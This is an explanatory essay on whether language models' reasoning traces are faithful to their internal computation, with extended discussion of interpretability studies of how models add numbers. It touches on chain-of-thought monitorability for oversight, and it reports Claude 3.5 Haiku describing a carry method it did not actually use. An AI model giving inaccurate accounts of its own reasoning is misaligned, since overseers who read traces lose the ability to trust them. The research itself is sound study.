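# Valid reasoning traces and the computation behind a language model's answer

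## Three questions to ask of a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. It tends to have a few steps, each usually a sentence or a single calculation, followed by a result. Models often do better when they write one. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in models by Pan, Liang and colleagues, reports that the gain appears mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic and is small or absent on many questions that only require knowledge.

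People also read traces to find out how a model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from April 2024 to June 2025. They estimated that 21.7% of the papers rely on the trace being a true account of the model's internal computation, either for part of their method or for a claim about safety.

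Whether a reasoning trace is adequate depends on what the reader wants from it. Someone checking homework wants to know whether the steps justify the answer. Someone hoping to control a model by reading its reasoning needs the answer to have depended on that reasoning. Someone studying how the model calculates needs the trace to describe the calculation that took place. A trace can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

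### Tokens, forward passes and two routes to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and produces one more token. Software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Whether "24" is one token or two depends on the model. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, as Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) note in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Such a model has to compute all of 4 × 6 in one forward pass. A model that splits numbers into digits only has to produce the 2 first and can leave the rest of the arithmetic to later passes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) treats these two cases as separate tasks.

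Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer a useful picture of the process. Imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard when something wipes your memory every ten seconds, and in each interval you may add a single word. Anything you want to keep has to go on the board. The tokens of a trace do the same job for a model, because they are all that carries over from one forward pass to the next. (In practice the software stores some internal values to save time, but the network could recompute every one of them from the tokens.)

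A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in a row. The model can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must pass through the trace at some point. A short calculation doesn't have to appear there.

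When a model writes its answer, its input contains both the question and the reasoning steps, and it can use any of it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) represent this as two paths in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. Information can travel from the prompt (P) through the trace (C) to the answer (A), written P → C → A, or directly from the prompt to the answer, written P → A. The second path, the direct route, is computation that goes from the question to the answer without using the content of the steps. A model can use both paths. The survey by Pan and colleagues describes evidence of models trying to solve a problem directly from the question while also following the written procedure, with the two processes merging in later layers.

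The same model can rely mainly on its reasoning trace for one task and mainly on the prompt for another. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) randomly replaced numbers in traces that GPT-3.5 had written. Accuracy fell from 74% to 2% on grade-school word problems, but only from 78% to 76% on additions of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. When they left the addition traces unchanged and added a remark to the instruction suggesting a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 23%. So for the additions, the model was taking its answer largely from the prompt, even though the trace contained full working. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But with any model, the presence of working, even correct working, is not enough to establish where the answer came from.

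### Support and causal role

Suppose we ask a model how many pens are on a desk that holds 4 boxes of 6 pens, plus 5 loose pens. The model writes "The boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 pens. Now add the loose ones," and answers 29.

Support is the logical relation between a trace and an answer. A reader can check it from the text alone. The trace here is valid, meaning that every step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and the answer follows from the steps.

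A trace's causal role is how much the answer would have changed if the trace had been different. Experimenters usually measure this by corruption, which means deliberately changing a step. Suppose an experimenter replaces 24 with 26 and has the model answer from there. If it now answers 31, it was using the number in the trace. If it still answers 29, it got the total some other way, presumably by the direct route. The original trace is the same in both cases, so reading it can't reveal its causal role. Jia and colleagues, who call this property necessity, stress the same point.

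Even the model that answers 31 has not relied on the trace alone, since the 5 appears only in the question. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that a model may not work exclusively from its trace even when injected errors damage its answers. An answer that stays at 29 also does not prove that the 24 contributed nothing. A model that draws on both the trace and the question might have used the number and still had enough information from the question to override a wrong one. The test measures whether that particular change to the trace would have changed the answer.

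A model can also make the mistake itself. If it writes that the boxes hold 26 pens and then answers 29, the answer is right but the trace doesn't support it. Adding 5 to 26 gives 31, so the model didn't get 29 from the 26 it wrote. This is a silent correction, in which the model returns to the right value after a wrong step without mentioning the error. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when the true length is 13, and then uses 13 when it adds up the sides a few lines later.

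The model might instead write 26 and answer 31, carrying the error into its answer. This trace is invalid for a different reason, because the multiplication is wrong but the last step follows from it. A reader who checks only whether the answer follows from the line above would pass this trace and fail the silent correction, although only the silent correction ends in the right total.

Errors can also cancel, so a right answer after a wrong step doesn't show that the step didn't matter. Suppose the model writes 26 for the boxes instead of 24, misreads the loose pens as 3 instead of 5 and writes that down too, and then gives the right answer, 29. If we change the 26 to 24 and the answer drops to 27, that is strong evidence that the answer depended on the number written for the boxes. If the answer stays at 29, the model more likely had the total already and wrote steps to match it.

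Because of cases like this, a right answer after a wrong step is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone has to confirm that the error would have made the answer wrong if the model had carried it through, as Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) did by hand for *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They also have to rule out chance. A model could use the 26, make a mistake in the addition, and arrive at 29 by luck. That might happen once, but it will not happen on a large share of several hundred problems.

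The table sets support against causal role for the pen problem.

| | The answer depended on the steps | The answer did not depend on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid trace** | The model writes 24 and answers 29. With 26 in place of 24, it answers 31. | The model writes 24 and answers 29. With 26 in place of 24, it still answers 29. |
| **Invalid trace** | The model writes 26 and answers 31. Or it writes 26 and 3 loose pens, and the errors cancel to give 29. | The model writes 26 and answers 29. |

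In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small networks from scratch on arithmetic chains with one intermediate step, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. (The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96.) The chain 4 × 6 + 5 → 24 + 5 → 29 fits this format. They define two extremes, stepwise and skip-step reasoning. In stepwise reasoning, the final number depends only on the middle expression, so 26 + 5 gives 31 whatever the question was. In skip-step reasoning, the final number depends only on the question, so the answer to 4 × 6 + 5 is 29 whatever the middle expression contains.

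A network trained only on correct chains could learn either habit and score perfectly, so its correct output can't show which one it learned. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the middle number at random and counted how often the network's preferred answer stayed the same. Networks trained on clean chains were stepwise. When the team put wrong middle numbers into a growing share of the training examples, little changed until that share passed a threshold, beyond which the networks began skipping the step. The researchers suggest that training favours the simpler rule, one operation instead of two, as long as the written middle number is reliable enough to be worth using. These are three-layer networks doing one kind of sum, so we can't infer anything about commercial models from the threshold itself. The experiment does show that ordinary training can produce both columns of the table's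 top row.

### Descriptive match

Suppose the trace is valid and, in the corruption test, replacing 24 with 26 changes the answer to 31. This result shows that the model used the trace, but not how it got 24.

A person asked how they multiplied 6 by 4 will say that they know their six times table, or that they added 6 four times. Nikankin and colleagues looked inside four language models, including two sizes of Llama 3, as they completed prompts like "226 − 68 =". They found that a small set of internal units did most of the calculation, each responding to a simple pattern in the numbers. One unit was active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of results in that range. Other units responded to patterns such as whether a number is even. No single unit determines the answer, but their combined effects give the correct number the highest score.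 Switching off the units whose patterns fitted a given problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units whose patterns did not. The researchers found no single procedure like those taught in school, and no stored list of answers. Their findings cover all four basic operations, including multiplication.

Those prompts were bare sums with no trace around them, so they don't show how a model computes a product in the middle of a trace, but it is fair to infer that it does so the same way. If it does, then when a model writes "I added 6 four times and got 24", the sentence is correct arithmetic, supports the answer and may well help produce it, but is a false account of what the network did. The sentence lacks descriptive match, which is agreement between the procedure a text states and the procedure the model carried out internally.

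Levy and colleagues make the same distinction with a program that uses no language. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each one is computed from all those before it by a fixed rule: multiply the first by the last, the second by the second-to-last, and so on, then add the products. For 42, that is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that prints each number and reads the list back needs the 14 to compute 42. But the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how to compute 42, because it doesn't include the rule. The program could also add 10 to each number it prints and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. It would then print 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still use every entry, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them.

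Levy and colleagues conclude that traces in general are not faithful explanations. The Catalan program alone supports a narrower claim, that a trace can help produce an answer without describing how the answer was produced. Korbak and colleagues grant that a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings, but they expect current models to use words more or less as people do, because they learned them from human text. A toy program can't settle whether they are right, because that is an empirical question about language models.

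Whether a trace matches the computation also depends on how much the trace describes. "4 × 6 = 24" on its own gives almost no information about method. "First the boxes, then the loose pens" describes an order of work, and a model whose total depends on the written 24 did work in that order. So a trace can match the computation at the level of its steps but not within one of them. Barez and colleagues allow for this. They don't require a trace to mention every internal operation, provided it gives a correct simplified picture of what caused what.

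A trace can also describe the computation accurately without contributing to it. A model might multiply and then add inside a single forward pass, write down the same two operations, and give an answer that would stay the same whatever number replaced the written 24. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning produced after the conclusion is already fixed may still be faithful.

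### What "faithful" has meant

Most of this literature uses the word "faithful", which has had at least two meanings. The older one comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which discusses explanations of language-processing systems in general. They call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and they were already complaining that papers kept inventing their own definitions. Lanham and colleagues, whose study inserts mistakes into traces, quote Jacovi and Goldberg's definition word for word.

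Yee and colleagues, who study how models recover from errors, count reasoning text as faithful if it "provides a valid or reasonable argument in support of the final conclusion". They also cite Jacovi and Goldberg, but their definition is much closer to support. They had people read each trace and judge whether the model had openly acknowledged an error before recovering from it. That is a sensible way to find out whether a text contains a good argument, but Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement of an explanation's quality as a test of faithfulness, arguing that it measures plausibility.

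The two definitions can disagree about two of the pen-problem traces. The valid trace whose 24 the model ignored contains a good argument for 29, so it is faithful by Yee and colleagues' definition. If the model reached 29 by some shortcut, the trace is unfaithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's. The trace in which the model wrote 26, added 5 and answered 31 is not a valid argument about the pens, so it is unfaithful by the first definition. But it may accurately record how the model went wrong, which would make it faithful by the second. Two studies using different definitions could therefore report opposite results on the same traces and both be correct. They would agree that the silent correction, where the model wrote 26 and then answered 29, is unfaithful. That is a standard example in the field, which may have helped to hide the difference between the definitions.

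Papers still define faithfulness in different ways. *FACT-E* (2026) scores what it calls intra-chain faithfulness by the logical dependencies between steps and the correctness of their content, which amounts to validity. Wang and colleagues use two definitions in one paper, one based on whether the chain is correct and the other on what happens when they change the middle step. Jia and colleagues leave correctness out and ask for three properties: the trace should make the answer predictable (low H(A|C), the uncertainty about the answer given the trace), it should mention everything relevant in the question, and changing it should change the answer. A trace that reads "26 + 5" and ends in 31 could meet all three.

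Barez and colleagues put most of this into one definition. They say a faithful trace must meet four conditions: its steps affect the conclusion, the conclusion depends on those steps, no important cause is left out, and the reasoning is sound. A few lines earlier, though, they write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The trace that runs from 26 to 31 can be faithful only if soundness is not required.

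## How models add numbers, and how they say they add them

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can add 36 and 59 in a single forward pass. When a user asks how it did so, it describes a different method from the one researchers found inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports both the calculation and the explanation. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the research method and tests it on the same sum.

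### Tracing 36 + 59

The network's two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process it and consist of units called neurons. Neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often does several unrelated jobs. The Anthropic team therefore trained new components, called features, to imitate the output of the MLP layers. Haiku's set had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. The team calls the network with features in place of neurons a replacement model.

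An attribution graph maps how the replacement model produced one output token from one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and "error nodes", which represent what the features did not reproduce. The links show how much each node increased or decreased another. To make these contributions add up exactly, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information attention moved but not why. They then discard the least influential nodes, typically about 90%, and group the rest by hand.

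Labelling features is easier than usual for addition because the team could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot where each feature was active. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and one for a pair of last digits appears as a regular grid.

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the rough size of each number lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95. The size estimate can be rough because 95 is 3 away from 92, while the next closest numbers ending in 5, 85 and 105, are 7 and 13 away. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a third path,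 with precision between that of these two.

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 is like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such entries. A feature turns on when the weighted total of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair of digits that adds to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If f is the weighted total for a pair, then

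f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides add up the contributions of the same four digits. If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too. The feature would then turn on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So the network has to recognise particular pairs first and gather them into sums afterwards.

### Testing the graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change features inside Haiku itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For 36 + 59, they take one group of features at a time and set each feature in it to the negative of its normal value.

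Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the features for rough size shut down the estimate and left the last-digit path alone. This is good evidence that Haiku has two paths, since each still worked without the other. The exact digits are harder to interpret. Adding 9 to itself in the ones column would give 98. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

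Haiku also uses the same pair feature in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a list of references, where Haiku predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume dates from 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

### Haiku's own explanation

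Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1, to get 9. This is the method children learn at school, and every step is correct. The researchers also computed a graph for the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as in the bare sum, so putting the question in words had not made Haiku switch to the school method.

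In the graph, as in the explanation, the network combines the 6 with the 9, but the feature for that pair leads to "ends in 5" and not to 15. The researchers identified nothing in the graph that corresponds to carrying a 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and people who explain addition usually describe carrying. It learns to add through a process that adjusts the network to make right answers more likely, whatever internal method produces them. The explanation therefore need not match the method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says more cautiously that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. The caution seems right. The researchers have evidence of a mismatch, but the cause they propose is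 a plausible guess, because they examined one finished model without varying its training, and their graph traces how the model produced the 95, not how it produced the explanation.

### What the mismatch can show

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. The case therefore shows only whether the explanation accurately describes the computation. It isn't evidence about whether steps that a model writes before answering, such as carries in written working, affect the answer.

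The question was also ambiguous. Someone who sees at once that 36 + 59 is one less than 36 + 60 might still write out the carrying if a teacher asked how they got the answer, because they take the question as a request to show their working. Haiku may have been answering the question in that sense. Its explanation would still be false as a report of its calculation, but we can't tell from the exchange whether Haiku was unable to describe that calculation or was giving a standard justification. The architecture doesn't rule out an accurate report, since attention can bring information from the position where the network computed 95 to the positions where it writes the explanation.

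The evidence is also limited to one exchange about one sum. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs and write that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One example shows that a correct explanation can misdescribe a calculation, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

The graph is also incomplete. Even with 30 million features, the replacement for Haiku's MLP layers had a normalised error of 21.7%. The graph contains only active features, so it misses features that mattered because something had switched them off. Changes to the replacement model and to the real one had similar effects one layer later, but the effects differed more over further layers. People can also mislabel features. The team first took the feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, when it had looked only at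 ordinary text.

These gaps matter less for the two paths, which the interventions support directly, than for the finding that the model doesn't carry. The method could have missed a carry in the error nodes or in the attention patterns that it holds fixed, so results from other methods are useful here.

### Heuristics, circles and digits

Several groups have studied addition in open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They mostly used Llama 3 models and an older model, GPT-J. None of the groups describes the method Haiku claimed to use, but they disagree about what the models do instead.

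Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a result falling within a certain range, and call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. They sorted the most important neurons into types by comparing each neuron's activity with a list of patterns they had drawn up, and could place 91% of them. When they switched off one type at a time, accuracy on the sums that fitted its pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Most answers survived because several types of neuron support each one.

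This experiment showed that neurons of a given type matter most for the sums they match. It is weaker evidence that the neurons form a "bag" with no further organisation. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that humans defined the types, and searching with a list of simple patterns will naturally find simple ones.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the way models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they could describe a number's internal representation as a position on several circles, plus a position on a line for its size. They call the combination a helix. Its ingredients for a number a are

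a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A circle's period, T, is the number of steps it takes to return to the start. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 share a point, so a number's position gives its last digit. To add two numbers, the model would turn by the first and then by the second, like the hand of a clock, so the researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm. For 36 + 59, the positions would be as follows.

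| Period of the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The other rows are useful even with the last one, because 94, 95 and 96 lie very close together on a circle of 100, and the smaller circles help to tell them apart.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then overwrote the model's internal representation of that number with the values their helix formula predicts for the right one, and measured how much the support for the right answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the model's real activity for the right number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial instead of a helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. So GPT-J uses the information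 the helix describes.

They had less success explaining how the network combines two helices into one. They suspect that it uses the identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they could not isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, looks more closely at that step in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked a question such as which month comes six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle reach February by turning halfway round from August.

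The evidence for this comes from moving internal activity between prompts. When the researchers moved the activity that holds the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama answered February about as often as it gets such questions right unaided. When they moved activity from a month question into a plain sum, Llama gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never a month. That count includes cases where it answered 114 instead of 14. The same test sometimes recovered the right number from questions that Llama had answered wrongly. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

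Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons there. The neurons fall into groups, and each group works on a circle with a single period. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%.

The evidence for the circles is weaker than the evidence for the neurons. To change Llama's answer by moving the sum to a new position on the circles, the researchers had to amplify the signal to ten times its natural strength. For this reason, a footnote in Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". An intervention that strong shows that the circles can control the answer, but something else may normally contribute to it too.

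*Modular Arithmetic* instead identifies separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. In the main test, the researchers ran 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the activity of the ones group with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups work separately, the answer should be 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, swaps of this kind produced exactly the intended change in 51% of cases for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were between 15% and 33.5%. So the digits are only partly separable. On average, the groups together include about 60% of the neurons in a layer of the smaller model, so they are a much less precise location than 28 neurons.

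These accounts disagree partly about vocabulary. A neuron for even results is a neuron for a circle of period 2, and a last-digit circuit has the same function as the circle of period 10. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku much like the heuristics of Nikankin and colleagues, and regard the two paths they found as roughly high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock. They prefer the phrase "Graph of Heuristics", because simple rules about the inputs feed into more complex rules about the result. But Ameisen and colleagues write that circles can't describe Haiku's features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95.

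The accounts differ most on how the model gets the tens digit of 36 + 59. Adding the numbers on a circle of period 100 gives 95 directly, without a carry. In Haiku's graph, the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum, also without a carry. But if a separate group of neurons adds 3 and 5, it gets 8, and something else has to supply the carried 1.

### Could the heuristics be a carry procedure?

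A carry procedure and a collection of heuristics may be compatible explanations. *Modular Arithmetic* raises the possibility that heuristic neurons are parts of digit circuits. For example, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group, and one that responds to even results was in the ones group. The idea is tentative because it comes from inspecting a small sample of neurons, but it is reasonable, since a neuron that belongs to an orderly procedure may look like a heuristic when examined alone.

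Let c, the carry, be 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The school method adds c to the tens. A network follows this method, at least in outline, if it has an internal state that depends on the ones digits in the same way as c, and if changing that state changes the tens digit by one. If Haiku has such a state, its explanation was roughly true as a description of the steps, however odd the individual features look.

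The published interventions on Haiku don't settle whether it carries the one. When the researchers suppressed the 6, the answer changed to 98. The tens digit stayed at 9, which is consistent with an estimate that the intervention didn't affect. But the school method would also give 98 if the ones had become 9 + 9, since they would still produce a carry. The changes to 91 and to 1998 are ambiguous in the same way. The better evidence against a carry is that the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly active when the last-digit path shut down.

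A cleaner test would replace the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 4. Both pairs give a last digit of 5, but only 6 + 9 produces a carry. If Haiku uses the school method, its answer should fall from 95 to 85. If it combines a last digit with a separate estimate, the answer should stay at 95.

*Modular Arithmetic* includes a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B. The researchers again ran 347 + 231 = 578, but this time took the activity of the ones group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the ones group also signals the carry, the answer should be 582. The largest shift was towards 572, which has the new last digit and no carry. The researchers conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries.

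That conclusion may be premature, because the researchers chose the neurons in each group using only sums without carries and could easily have missed neurons that signal a carry. The result also doesn't fit a simple version of the two-path account. The number nearest to 578 that ends in 2 is 582, so a model that combined an intact estimate with the new last digit should have been more likely to answer 582. The researchers averaged over 200 pairs of sums, and for many such pairs the nearest number would be the one without the carry. Analyzing those pairs separately from the rest would make the experiment more informative.

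A model's mistakes may also be evidence of how it adds. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that read the carry from a model's internal activity. It treats a digit that is one too low as a missed carry and a digit that is one too high as an unneeded carry. But a poor estimate can cause the same mistakes. If the model estimated 36 + 59 as 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also the result of leaving out the carry.

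The direction of the mistakes could distinguish the two explanations. With only two numbers to add, a carry error in 36 + 59 can make the answer ten too low (85) but never ten too high (105), so an answer of 105 must come from some other mistake.

The most direct way to look for the carry, c, is to find the part of the network's activity that holds it and swap that part between sums. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Parasite Features*. They could not find a carry when they restricted the search to rotations of the space of internal activity, a standard restriction. A slightly more flexible search found something that behaved like a carry, but they argue that it was spurious.

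They explain this with an example from grammar. A model may have one internal direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" and an unrelated one that changes "is" to "are". A search that can combine them can create a switch that makes the verb plural whenever the subject is a woman, although the model follows no such rule. Similarly, a search could connect a direction that happens to distinguish sums with carries to another that adds ten to the result. The combination would pass the swap test even if the model never connects the two. So passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Failing it isn't decisive either, because the search may have covered the wrong part of the model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own failed attempt to control a model through a carry signal.

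Researchers have explained addition more fully in very small networks. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer network trained only to add, and found that it handles the digits in parallel, with different procedures for different positions. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, verified the whole algorithm of a small addition network, including the rare cases. The accounts of Haiku and Llama fall well short of that standard. On the available evidence, the school method looks like a poor description of how Haiku added 36 and 59, mainly because Haiku still produced the estimate without the last digit.

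## Written arithmetic whose steps are used

Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. When a model does write out steps for simple arithmetic, there is good evidence that it uses the written results in later steps.

### When each result appears

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine open models small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three solved examples in the prompt showed the models what to write:

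A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6.

Every value is a single digit. Harder versions have a third calculation or include an equation that the answer doesn't need. Apart from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the models solved almost all of them.

To find out when a model computes B, the team trained a separate probe for every token position and layer to read B from the model's internal activity. No sum in the test problems had appeared in the probes' training data, so a probe could not memorise that 2 + 3 goes with 5. The team took a value to be computed at the first token where at least one probe was more than 90% accurate.

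While Qwen2.5-7B was reading the question, the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time and the best probe for A 17.9%. (Several other models scored almost exactly the same for A, which suggests that the probe was only predicting the most common digit.) The probe for B passed 90% accuracy just before the model wrote the 5 in "B = 5", and the probe for A did so just before the model wrote the final 6. All nine models followed this pattern. When a puzzle included an equation that the answer didn't need, no probe on Qwen read its result correctly more than 44% of the time, so the model may not have computed it.

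A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, though. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tried to read something much simpler, a digit that appears in the question. At the last token of the prompt, an ordinary probe on Qwen2.5-7B found the digit only 13% to 27% of the time, depending on the layer. Comparing prompts that differed only in that digit recovered it 85% of the time on average, so the ordinary probe had missed information that was there. A probe's success is ambiguous too, because a probe that seems to read the sum 5 may be detecting the 2 and the 3.

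### Changing the trace from inside

Interventions are better evidence. Kudo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on two puzzles with different answers, then copied the model's internal activity at one equation from the second run into the first. The model often gave the second puzzle's answer when the equation was in the trace, but rarely when it was in the question.

The influence was also short-range. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the written "B = 5" but hardly at all on the "B = 2 + 3" before it. The model seems to have copied the 5 from its own text, since adding 2 and 3 again would have made the 5 depend on the earlier equation.

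This format understates the question's importance. The trace repeats the question's equations, and the researchers kept that copy fixed, so a change to the question could not affect the answer through it. The test is still the right one for measuring the question's direct effect on the answer, which was small with the trace in place.

Merin repeated the exercise with a shorter trace, in which Qwen writes only "B = 5, A = 6" and so has to go back to the question. Replacing the model's activity at the end of B's equation changed the B it wrote in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the part that encodes the digit at that position had the same effect, while replacing the part that encodes the sum, with the digit's influence removed, changed B in only 2%. The model seems to have returned to the question for the numbers to add, not for a finished sum. Merin concludes more cautiously that the tests don't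 establish whether Qwen already held the sum in some form before it began to write. The evidence is clearer for what happened after Qwen wrote B. At the written digit, replacing the part of the activity that encodes B changed A as predicted in 81% of pairs.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute their answers while writing, and that the traces are therefore "faithful reflections of the model's internal computation". They define faithfulness as the causal relationship between the trace and the answer, and their interventions support the claim well in that sense for these puzzles. The phrase "internal computation" goes beyond this evidence, because they did not test how the model got from 2 + 3 to 5. They also do not address whether the model had already decided what to write before it started.

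### Taking the steps away, and editing them

Models do noticeably worse at the same kind of puzzle when they have to answer without writing out the steps. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, told Qwen2.5-72B to give only the final value of a chain of equations. The model was right on 99.8% of three-step problems, 83.2% of four-step problems and 65.2% of five-step problems. Listing the equations in reverse order reduced the five-step score to 14.9%. With written steps, even much smaller Qwen models scored nearly 100% whatever the order.

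Yu also trained probes, which found the first value and the final answer but hardly any of the values between them, and suspects that the model was guessing from experience. The probes alone can't establish that, for the reasons above. Merin reports a stronger test of the two-step puzzles, again on Qwen2.5-7B, which replaces all of the model's activity, in every layer, at the five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer. If the model had worked out B early and was carrying it forward, the answer should change to match the new B. This happened in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the activity at one of the original digits. A second version of the test left open the possibility that a weak form of the answer was already present (it had an effect in 8% of pairs), but there was no sign of B stored as a separate result, as it is in a written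 trace.

A written intermediate result can also be edited to test whether the model uses it. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to do long multiplication digit by digit. To work out 8493 × 7, the model writes that 3 × 7 = 21, so the digit is 1 and the carry is 2, then moves on to 9 × 7, and ends with 59451. The researchers changed the carry from 2 to 4, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The next column became 63 + 4 = 67 instead of 63 + 2 = 65, and the model wrote 59471, which is the wrong product but follows correctly from the edited carry.

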